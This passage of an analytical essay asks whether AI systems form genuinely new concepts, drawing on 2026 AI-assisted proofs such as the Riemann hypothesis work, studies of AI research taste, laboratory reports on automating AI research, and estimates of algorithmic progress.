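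This problem is a particularly useful test because mathematicians had said in advance what they thought a proof would require. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March 2026, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure it needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October, he guessed that a proof might come in 2050.

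AI systems had already made partial progress. In August, an unreleased version of Claude drew on earlier research to raise the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros lie within a narrower band around the line. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that this proof used many things people had toyed with but had not managed to put together. At first glance, he thought the November proof used completely different ingredients.

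*The architecture of the announced proof* divides the November argument into three steps:

- Alpöge and Claude bound a certain weighted sum over primes from above, by slightly more than the square root of the range.
- A zero on the far side of the line would push the sum over this bound somewhere, so no such zero exists.
- The zeta function has a mirror symmetry, which then rules out zeros on the near side as well.

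*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) locates the difficulty in the first step. For this, Alpöge and Claude adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 on a similar problem in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov needed to limit the number of solutions, *N*, of an equation. He built an auxiliary polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero to a high order, *m*, which means that its first *m* − 1 derivatives vanish there too. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros if each counts as many times as its order. So

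*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

A higher order of vanishing gives a tighter limit. But the method depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has the same effect as raising the order of vanishing by one. For primes up to *x*, the chain has about √*x* lifts, a length Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

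Number theorists have used theta lifts for about half a century, and the other main tools are also established. The use of a chain of lifts as a substitute for order of vanishing appears to be new. This fits the second half of Tao's forecast, a new connection between separate areas. In Boden's terms, it could be a combination of familiar ideas. But if mathematicians can now use this "order of vanishing" for whole numbers in other problems, it will count as a new concept, because whole numbers previously had no counterpart to order of vanishing.

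Claude didn't produce it alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case he already understood, and he says Claude outpaced him only near the end. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey and Claude to a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

An argument from an AI system has already become a starting point for a different and much harder theorem, within six weeks of its release. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins with a version of Stepanov's argument that OpenAI had released on October 6. This shows that AI-generated ideas can be fruitful, but it doesn't show that they are basic concepts, since the argument descends from Stepanov's.

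### Looking for the concept in the code

It is hard to tell whether the proof contains new concepts, because Alpöge released it only as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Independent teams confirmed within a day that it is correct. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the checking, told Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is". James Maynard of Oxford thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was conceptual theory-building and how much used existing techniques.

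On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed every check. Much of the original was evidently unnecessary, as Alpöge himself had said. Some of the reduction may also come from fitting more into each line, since a more readable edition takes 300,000 lines.

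The short version should make it easier to measure what is new. Lean requires an explicit definition for every object, and in a proof this compressed, a definition is likely to survive only if it shortens the rest of the proof by more than its own length. Researchers could list the definitions that are not in Mathlib or the published literature, replace each one with its expansion, and see how much longer the proof becomes. A definition that made this proof much shorter and then shortened proofs of other theorems would meet the standard for a new concept. Rubinstein has begun part of this work with a 265-page draft guide that includes a census of the published results behind the code.

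Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has worked on the hypothesis without AI for almost twelve years. On the same day, he released an unfinished draft of a proof that takes a completely different approach. If he completes it, mathematicians could compare the two proofs to see which introduces more that others can use.

### An algorithm whose ideas came from AI

The clearest statement that the ideas came from AI is about minimum spanning trees, a topic in computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest way to connect a group of towns by cable. Otakar Borůvka published a method for finding one in 1926. It first adds the cheapest link from each town, which joins the towns into groups. It then adds the cheapest link from each group to another group, and repeats this until only one group is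 left. Each round at least halves the number of groups, so a thousand towns need at most ten rounds.

Computer scientists wanted an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one in 1995, but it depends on random choices. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness by using the soft heap, a new way of storing data that saves time by letting a small share of its entries be wrong. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that achieves the proportional running time without randomness. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the work themselves.

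This credits AI with the ideas, but a new idea for one algorithm may not be a new concept. Chazelle's soft heap is a good standard for comparison, since other researchers have used it in algorithms for different problems. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing costs, although they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, theirs has always run in linear time. The new algorithm would then bring little practical gain, and most of its value would lie in whatever new understanding the proof contains.

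### Do celebrated human proofs meet the standard?

A common reply to doubts about AI's originality is that human mathematicians also mostly recombine known ideas. For example, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s using elliptic curves, modular forms and Barry Mazur's theory of deformations. Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet had already connected elliptic curves and modular forms to Fermat's equation. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem solved before 2026, using an equation for smoothing curved spaces that Richard Hamilton had introduced twenty years earlier.

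Both proofs also produced new tools. Wiles and Richard Taylor devised a technique, now called patching, that number theorists have extended to many other problems. Perelman introduced a form of entropy for curved spaces that is now standard. So the reply answers anyone who dismisses an AI proof because it uses familiar ideas, but an AI proof still has to produce something like patching to match these two.

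Human mathematics also contains deeper changes. To find out which equations have solutions that can be written in terms of roots, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries among the solutions rather than the numbers themselves. This led to the idea of a group, which is now used in much of mathematics and physics. Nothing yet known about the 2026 proofs is comparable. But the AI proofs are only a few weeks or months old, whereas Galois's main work was first printed in 1846, 14 years after his death, and took decades more to enter the textbooks. Very few human mathematicians have matched Galois either, so AI could automate most mathematical research without doing so.

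There is also a selection effect. OpenAI released about 700 results at once in October, but Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides from the same month, that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with enormous amounts of compute. Perhaps AI is solving the problems that existing concepts can reach, and the rest need new ones. The Riemann hypothesis is an important case because many mathematicians thought it needed new concepts. Either they were wrong, or Claude and Alpöge found those concepts. If the mathematicians were wrong, the barrier may still exist, but it blocks much less than people assumed.

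### Solving problems and building theories

Some mathematicians think the proofs lack what matters most in mathematics. David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026) describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of these definitions to settle a classical conjecture, and that result made his name. He thinks mathematicians give definitions too little credit compared with theorems.

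In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argued in September that OpenAI had produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution, because a solution has to be a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. They added that mathematics includes developing concepts, asking new questions and unifying distant areas. Tao (2026) expressed a similar view on September 3, days before the announcements, when he warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He saw little direct practical value in the answer, because engineers already simulate fluids well. In his October slides, he called problem solving a proxy for more valuable goals and said it worked well as a proxy only while proofs were scarce.

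Others are more impressed by what AI has already done. In October, Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). Maynard expects the Riemann proof to bring great understanding, according to the report quoted by Off the Kuff.

Whether people understand an AI's proofs is a separate question from whether the proofs contain new concepts. Not understanding them is a serious loss for mathematics, but it doesn't show a limit on AI, because a system can use a concept that nobody has explained to humans. AlphaZero did so for years. If the aim is to automate research, an unexplained concept may be nearly as useful as an explained one, although it makes the research harder to supervise.

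The other complaint is that AI solves problems without forming concepts at all. Bessis's career is partial evidence against this, because the proof of the conjecture turned out to need his definition. Rewarding a system only for proving the conjecture would also have encouraged it to find the definition. Rewards for proving theorems can therefore encourage new concepts indirectly, at least when a hard enough problem requires them.

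It gives no such reward for choosing a good problem. People posed the questions in all five cases, some of them long before computers existed. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer measurements. He thinks AI could have sped up the work but would not have come up with the right questions. This is his judgement, and the 2026 results neither support nor refute it.

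### Outside mathematics

In the empirical sciences, the argument is about frameworks, the sets of concepts that determine what scientists measure and what counts as an explanation. Asimov Press, which publishes essays on science, has argued that AI predicts well within a framework but does not replace it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits this description because it transformed the study of protein structure without changing its basic concepts. Biologists had already established that a protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its shape, and had worked out more than a hundred thousand shapes for AlphaFold to learn from.

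Replacing a framework might be especially hard for AI because a better framework may not be more accurate at first. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the solar system but kept circular orbits, and his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. In his March interview *Terence Tao*, Dwarkesh Patel notes that it can take decades or longer to confirm a correct idea, and that scientists keep such ideas alive by judgement they can't fully articulate. Scoring theories on accuracy alone would have given little reason to prefer Newton's and would have favoured Ptolemy's over Copernicus's.

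The best counterexample to the Asimov Press argument is a fairly modest one from 2025, when Wentao Yu and colleagues at Emory University trained a neural network on the measured paths of dust particles suspended in an electrically charged gas. The network inferred the forces between the particles very accurately and showed that two common assumptions were wrong, including that a particle's charge is strictly proportional to its size. But the researchers had specified which kinds of force to look for, so the network corrected accepted physics within a framework that people had chosen.

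Attempts at larger results have so far failed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity, without success, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Physicists have failed at the same task for about ninety years, so the failure is weak evidence of a limit specific to AI.

Many working scientists have more hypotheses than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Tao expects the same in research generally. He told Patel that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless and moved the bottleneck to verifying them, as The Decoder reports in *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

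A growing backlog doesn't show that the hypotheses are conceptually new, because scientists could have hundreds that all use the same familiar concepts. Better concepts might even shorten the backlog by showing which hypotheses are worth testing. The survey is evidence that more ideas of the current kind would not speed up science much, whether or not there is an abstraction barrier.

### What a proof checker makes possible

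Mathematics avoids most of this delay. Tao lists three features that make it suitable for AI: anyone can verify a proof objectively, the work needs no physical experiments, and there is a large body of good material to learn from. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and lose only computing time, because the proof assistant Lean rejects them. It can also pursue a strange idea through many steps while Lean checks the logic of each one, a check Copernicus did not have.

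AI research has some of the same advantages. It takes place on computers, its literature is online, and researchers can run a program to see whether it works. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI considers this possible, but says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding.

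How well a result can be tested probably matters more than its subject. A faster version of an existing program is almost as easy to check as a proof, since it only has to give the same outputs in less time. A new training method is harder to check, because scores vary from run to run and a method that helps a small model may not help one a thousand times larger. Finding out whether it does can take weeks and a great deal of computing. A proposal to measure something new is harder still to check, because researchers can't use existing scores to tell whether the new measure is better. If quick and reliable feedback explains much of AI's success in mathematics, AI should improve programs well before it can reliably find new concepts for AI research.

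## How well do AI systems choose and pursue questions in AI research?

Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested AI systems on AI research, and their results seem to conflict. On experiments with a clear score, the best model used computing power more than twice as efficiently as human experts. When agents worked on open questions from two unpublished papers, the researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the agents' papers. When models proposed their own research, their ideas seldom matched what people in the same field later did.

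All three studies concern research taste, the ability to pick promising problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Neither requires new concepts, since a researcher with excellent taste can spend a whole career running good experiments with familiar ideas. A study of taste is therefore only sometimes a study of the abstraction barrier.

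### Experiments on a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured tactical taste on eight problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. They keep the tasks secret but published an example they did not use. In it, the researcher is given about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select the 500 million that will best train a small language model. The score is the model's prediction error averaged over the languages, with each weighted equally, although there are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher therefore has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, as well as how to recognise junk.

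The model under test describes an experiment to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes all the code, runs the experiment on a single graphics processor, and reports the results, including a score on practice data. The model under test then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. The final result is a score on hidden data. Every tested model works with the same coder, so differences in the results mostly come from the choice of experiments.

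Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each task under the same conditions as the models, without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task set the baseline for a measure called the compute multiplier:

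compute multiplier = (expert's processor hours to reach a score) / (model's processor hours to reach it).

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Of 20 models released since 2023, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task.

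The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they use, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So models are rapidly getting faster at reaching a given result, but their final results are improving no faster than before. This could mean that they search familiar ideas more efficiently without finding much beyond them, or that each further gain on these tasks is harder to get, for people as well as machines.

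### No inventions, from models or experts

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed submissions combine published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one published component.
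- Invented submissions contain at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

Fable found no Invented submissions, and none among about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. None of the human experts' submissions were Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

The human sample is too small to rule out that experts are somewhat more inventive than the models. If experts invented something in one run out of twenty, about 24 human runs would still have a 29% chance of producing no inventions. If models invented at the same rate, the chance of seeing none in 540 runs would be less than one in a hundred billion.

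The result shows that a model can beat experts at this kind of work without inventing anything. It is weaker evidence of what models could do if they had to invent, because forty processor hours leave little time to develop a new idea, and a sensible researcher with a deadline tries known methods first.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no predefined score. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was designed to expect.

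Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access. The researchers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they responded poorly when the first tests gave disappointing results. The tabular agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small or artificial tests. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper concluding that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

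Automated reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were weak, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

These failures are relevant to concept formation because a researcher whose hypotheses have all failed may need to describe the problem in a new way, which the agents didn't try to do. But the agents also gave up on hypotheses they hadn't properly tested, so better research habits might have been enough without a new concept.

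The study also covered only two questions, and its reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for being sceptical that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the software around Opus was to blame, the team repeated the tabular question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found realistic data, which the Opus agent had barely used, but it also made no original contribution.

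Blind review has given a more favourable result. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. They submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One scored high enough for acceptance. However, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted, and people had selected the system's most promising work beforehand. The successful paper also reported a negative result, which was the kind of result the workshop sought.

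Yamada and colleagues list underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failings. They also say it is unclear how far AI can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps of science. The models they used for the workshop papers are now far out of date.

### Guessing what researchers will do next

A test of strategic taste has to let the model choose its own problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let six models search the literature published through 2025 in four areas of AI research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with 11,566 papers released in the same areas between January and August 2026.

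Zhong and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a proposal and a paper agreed on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer kinds of agreement counted for more. They measured the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another in the same way. The AI proposals scored about 26% of the human level on the literature they cited and 18% on their ideas.

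Most of the shortfall was in concrete approaches. For example, one human paper deals with models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Fetching experts that are not in fast memory wastes time, so the paper's method retrains the part of the model that chooses experts to prefer recently used ones. One AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. Another proposal from the same AI system did choose the human paper's approach.

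Human researchers also rarely choose the same approach as one another. Depending on the area, 19% to 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with a similar paper, but only 4% to 7% shared an approach. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched at most 3.5% of the human problems and 0.6% of the human approaches.

Zhong and colleagues' data show that matching human ideas is a poor measure of a proposal's quality, and the researchers accept that a close match does not imply merit. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, had matched the most human ideas, but its proposals received the worst ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that had matched the fewest, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

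This bias is especially serious for the abstraction barrier. If a model proposed an approach that used an entirely new concept, no human paper would match it, and the test would count it as a failure whether the idea was brilliant or bad.

The blind ratings help separate the two. Reviewers rated expected success from 0 to 100, giving the AI proposals an average of 50 and the papers 71. The gap was 15 points where a proposal had a human counterpart and 26 where it had none, so most of the unusual proposals were probably just weaker. The comparison still favours the papers, because researchers tend to publish ideas that worked and nobody had tested the proposals. Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have lowered their ratings. Zhong and colleagues tested cheap or openly available models, none of them close to the strongest of 2026.

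Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found a pattern closer to what we would expect if the barrier exists. For each human paper, they identified earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave models the titles and summaries of those earlier papers, and asked for a new idea. The models mostly proposed connecting or combining existing lines of work, while the human papers varied more in how they framed a gap and what they contributed. The models may prefer recombination, but the task could also explain the result, because anyone given a short list of papers and asked for an idea is likely to connect them. The human authors had read much more than the list.

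### How the results fit together

The three tests differ in almost everything except their subject.

| Test | Who set the problem | What counted as success | Feedback along the way | Bearing on new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The testers | A score on hidden data | A score after each experiment | Direct: a search for new components found none |
| Shadow evaluations | The papers' authors | The authors' judgement | Automated reviews | Indirect: agents did not rethink the problem when their hypotheses failed |
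| IdeaTaste | The model, within a given area | Resemblance to later human papers | None | Very little: a new concept would lower the match |

The models also differed, but that cannot fully explain the different results, because Opus 4.8 took part in two of the tests. It had a compute multiplier of 0.84 as a researcher in TasteVal, close to the expert baseline, and it also wrote the two rejected papers. A model can therefore be about as good as an expert at improving a score and still do badly when it has to decide what would count as an answer.

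Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this difference with a harder version of four tasks, in which models were told that a score existed but not how it worked, and were given no practice data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts did not try the harder version and would probably have done worse on it too.

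Opus 5.0 coped fairly sensibly with an unclear score, often by building its own test from public data that resembled the hidden data it expected. So an unclear score probably makes models less efficient but not helpless. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had no score and also had to judge which results would be worth having and when an approach was worth trying again.

In IdeaTaste, the models never ran experiments, so they had no results to correct a poor idea. Zhong and colleagues let two models write up to 17 times as many proposals, but the match with human ideas levelled off well below the human level. If finding a good concept is a matter of search, extra attempts help only when the system gets feedback on which ones are better.

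### Having ideas or judging them

AI researchers disagree about which part of this work is hardest to automate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought the bottleneck was validation, because a model can easily produce many ideas but has trouble identifying the good ones. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

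Some of the evidence since then supports the two who emphasised validation. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had scored. According to Zhong and colleagues, models in that study rated unsound ideas as sound. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

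This test also rewards agreement with human researchers, who had trouble agreeing with each other. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, which the models could not do. According to a reply in the online discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers had agreed no more than chance would predict before they talked. A human expert working alone might therefore do no better than Fable 5.

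In TasteVal, the people with the best runs first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

Poor habits may be part of the reason. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its measured efficiency rose by 38%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

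The shadow evaluations don't clearly support either side. The agents had reasonable ideas, and the automated reviews found real faults, but the agents made poor use of the reviews' verdicts. It is also unclear how good those verdicts were. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

New concepts often do badly at first, as Copernicus's did, so a system that abandons its best hypothesis after one small test would have trouble with new concepts even if it could form them. An apparent inability to invent could partly be a lack of persistence, which developers may find easier to fix.

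### What the laboratories report

AI companies can observe how much of their own research AI does, but outsiders can check little of what they report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code at that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that the share had passed 90% in September. These figures show that Anthropic has automated most of its programming, but they don't show who thought of what to program.

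According to The State of AI, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, as they would without AI. The same account says Claude still fell short mainly in choosing goals. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. The two estimates are compatible if much of the extra output is work that was not limiting the pace of research.

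Another figure comes closer to measuring who directs the research. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be too high or too low in ways that are hard to detect from outside.

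A model can also lead a piece of work without inventing anything. For example, it might take a problem from its supervisor, design twenty experiments and combine three published methods. If Claude works at Anthropic much as it does in TasteVal, nearly all of the 26% is tuning, combining and modifying known methods. A rapid rise in this share is therefore compatible with an abstraction barrier.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

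The best evidence that a machine can form its own concepts for AI research comes from a system without a language model. Most reinforcement learning relies on a human concept called value, the total reward that an agent can expect from now on:

*V* = expected total of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that predicts value can compare an action's result with its prediction, and take that action more often if the result was better. Researchers decided that agents should predict value, and wrote the formulas by which agents learn from those predictions.

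Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature*, left both decisions to a machine. Their agents make extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, determines how each agent should adjust its predictions and its behaviour. The meta-network starts with random settings, so its first learning rule is useless. Many agents then use this rule to learn different games. An automated procedure works out which changes to the meta-network would have made the agents perform better, applies them and repeats the process. The extra predictions gradually acquire a meaning because some meanings help agents learn.

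The resulting rule beat or matched the best human-designed rules on several difficult benchmarks. It also worked in games not used in its discovery, which had very different images and controls. Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions anticipated events such as large rewards and changes in how undecided the agent would be about its next actions. Both are easy to describe in existing terms, but nobody had told the system to predict them.

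In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) report that an earlier system, built by some of the same researchers, replaced the concept of value with its own alternative. The system trained only on toy problems, but the resulting learning rule also worked on Atari games. In both cases, the learned predictions were part of a rule that helped with tasks the system had not trained on, which is one of the main requirements for a new concept. To confirm that the predictions themselves made the difference, researchers would need to remove them and measure how much performance falls.

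The discovery took a great deal of trial and error. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up, puts the experience used to discover the best version from the Atari games at about 34 billion game steps, or more than 70 years of continuous play at 15 steps per second, a common rate in Atari research. The system also had a clear score in every game, which most research questions lack.

Neither system learned from human writing, so they cannot show whether a language model could form such a concept by itself. A language model working as a researcher might not need to, because it could set up a similar search as an experiment and use whatever the search finds. It would first have to suspect that value was not the best thing to predict and leave that part of the algorithm open to the search, a choice that people made in both of these projects.

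## How much of AI's progress has depended on new concepts?

An abstraction barrier would matter little to AI research if the field advances mostly by building bigger computers and refining known methods. Machines could then do most of the work of improving AI without forming new concepts. Researchers have tried to measure how much each kind of change has contributed since 2012, and their results differ widely.

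### Measuring better methods in units of computing

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by efficiency, or how much computing a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs three times as many operations as a new one to reach the same score, the new method has a gain of 3. Genewein and colleagues cite AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The computing needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year. They multiply this by 1.5 for cheaper hardware and 2.5 for higher spending, which gives 11.25, then round down to estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year.

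*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Including the later stages of training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

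The estimates are uncertain partly because companies often keep their computing budgets secret. Some of the statistical models also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that some similar-looking estimates measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it. All of these figures can also include gains from better training data, so a high rate of progress doesn't by itself show that researchers are having many new ideas.

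### Many small changes or one large one?

Genewein and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues, attribute AI's gains largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Small changes can add up to a large gain, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. On average, each improvement made training only about 4.4% faster.

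Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest the opposite. They removed or replaced components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. Together, these components and the switch to the transformer itself reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues found.

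To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes to compare transformers with the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was standard before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Some algebra shows why this matters. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as *C*⁻ᵃ for the old network and *C*⁻ᵇ for the new one, where *C* is the amount of computing and *b* is larger than *a*. The computing saved by switching is then

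gain ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*).

If *a* were 0.08 and *b* were 0.10, the gain would grow as *C*^0.2, so using 100,000 times as much computing would make the gain ten times larger without any new ideas. A single change can therefore look like steady algorithmic progress for years, as long as budgets keep growing.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 budgets and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the shares below are calculated from their logarithms.

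| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row shows that a large gain doesn't always need a new concept. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They found this mainly by measuring an existing relationship more accurately.

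The table's figure of 352 is much less certain than it looks. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. At 2017 budgets, which require less extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 77. They report that Ho and colleagues' statistical approach gave about 60 for the same change, so the two methods agree fairly well at those budgets.

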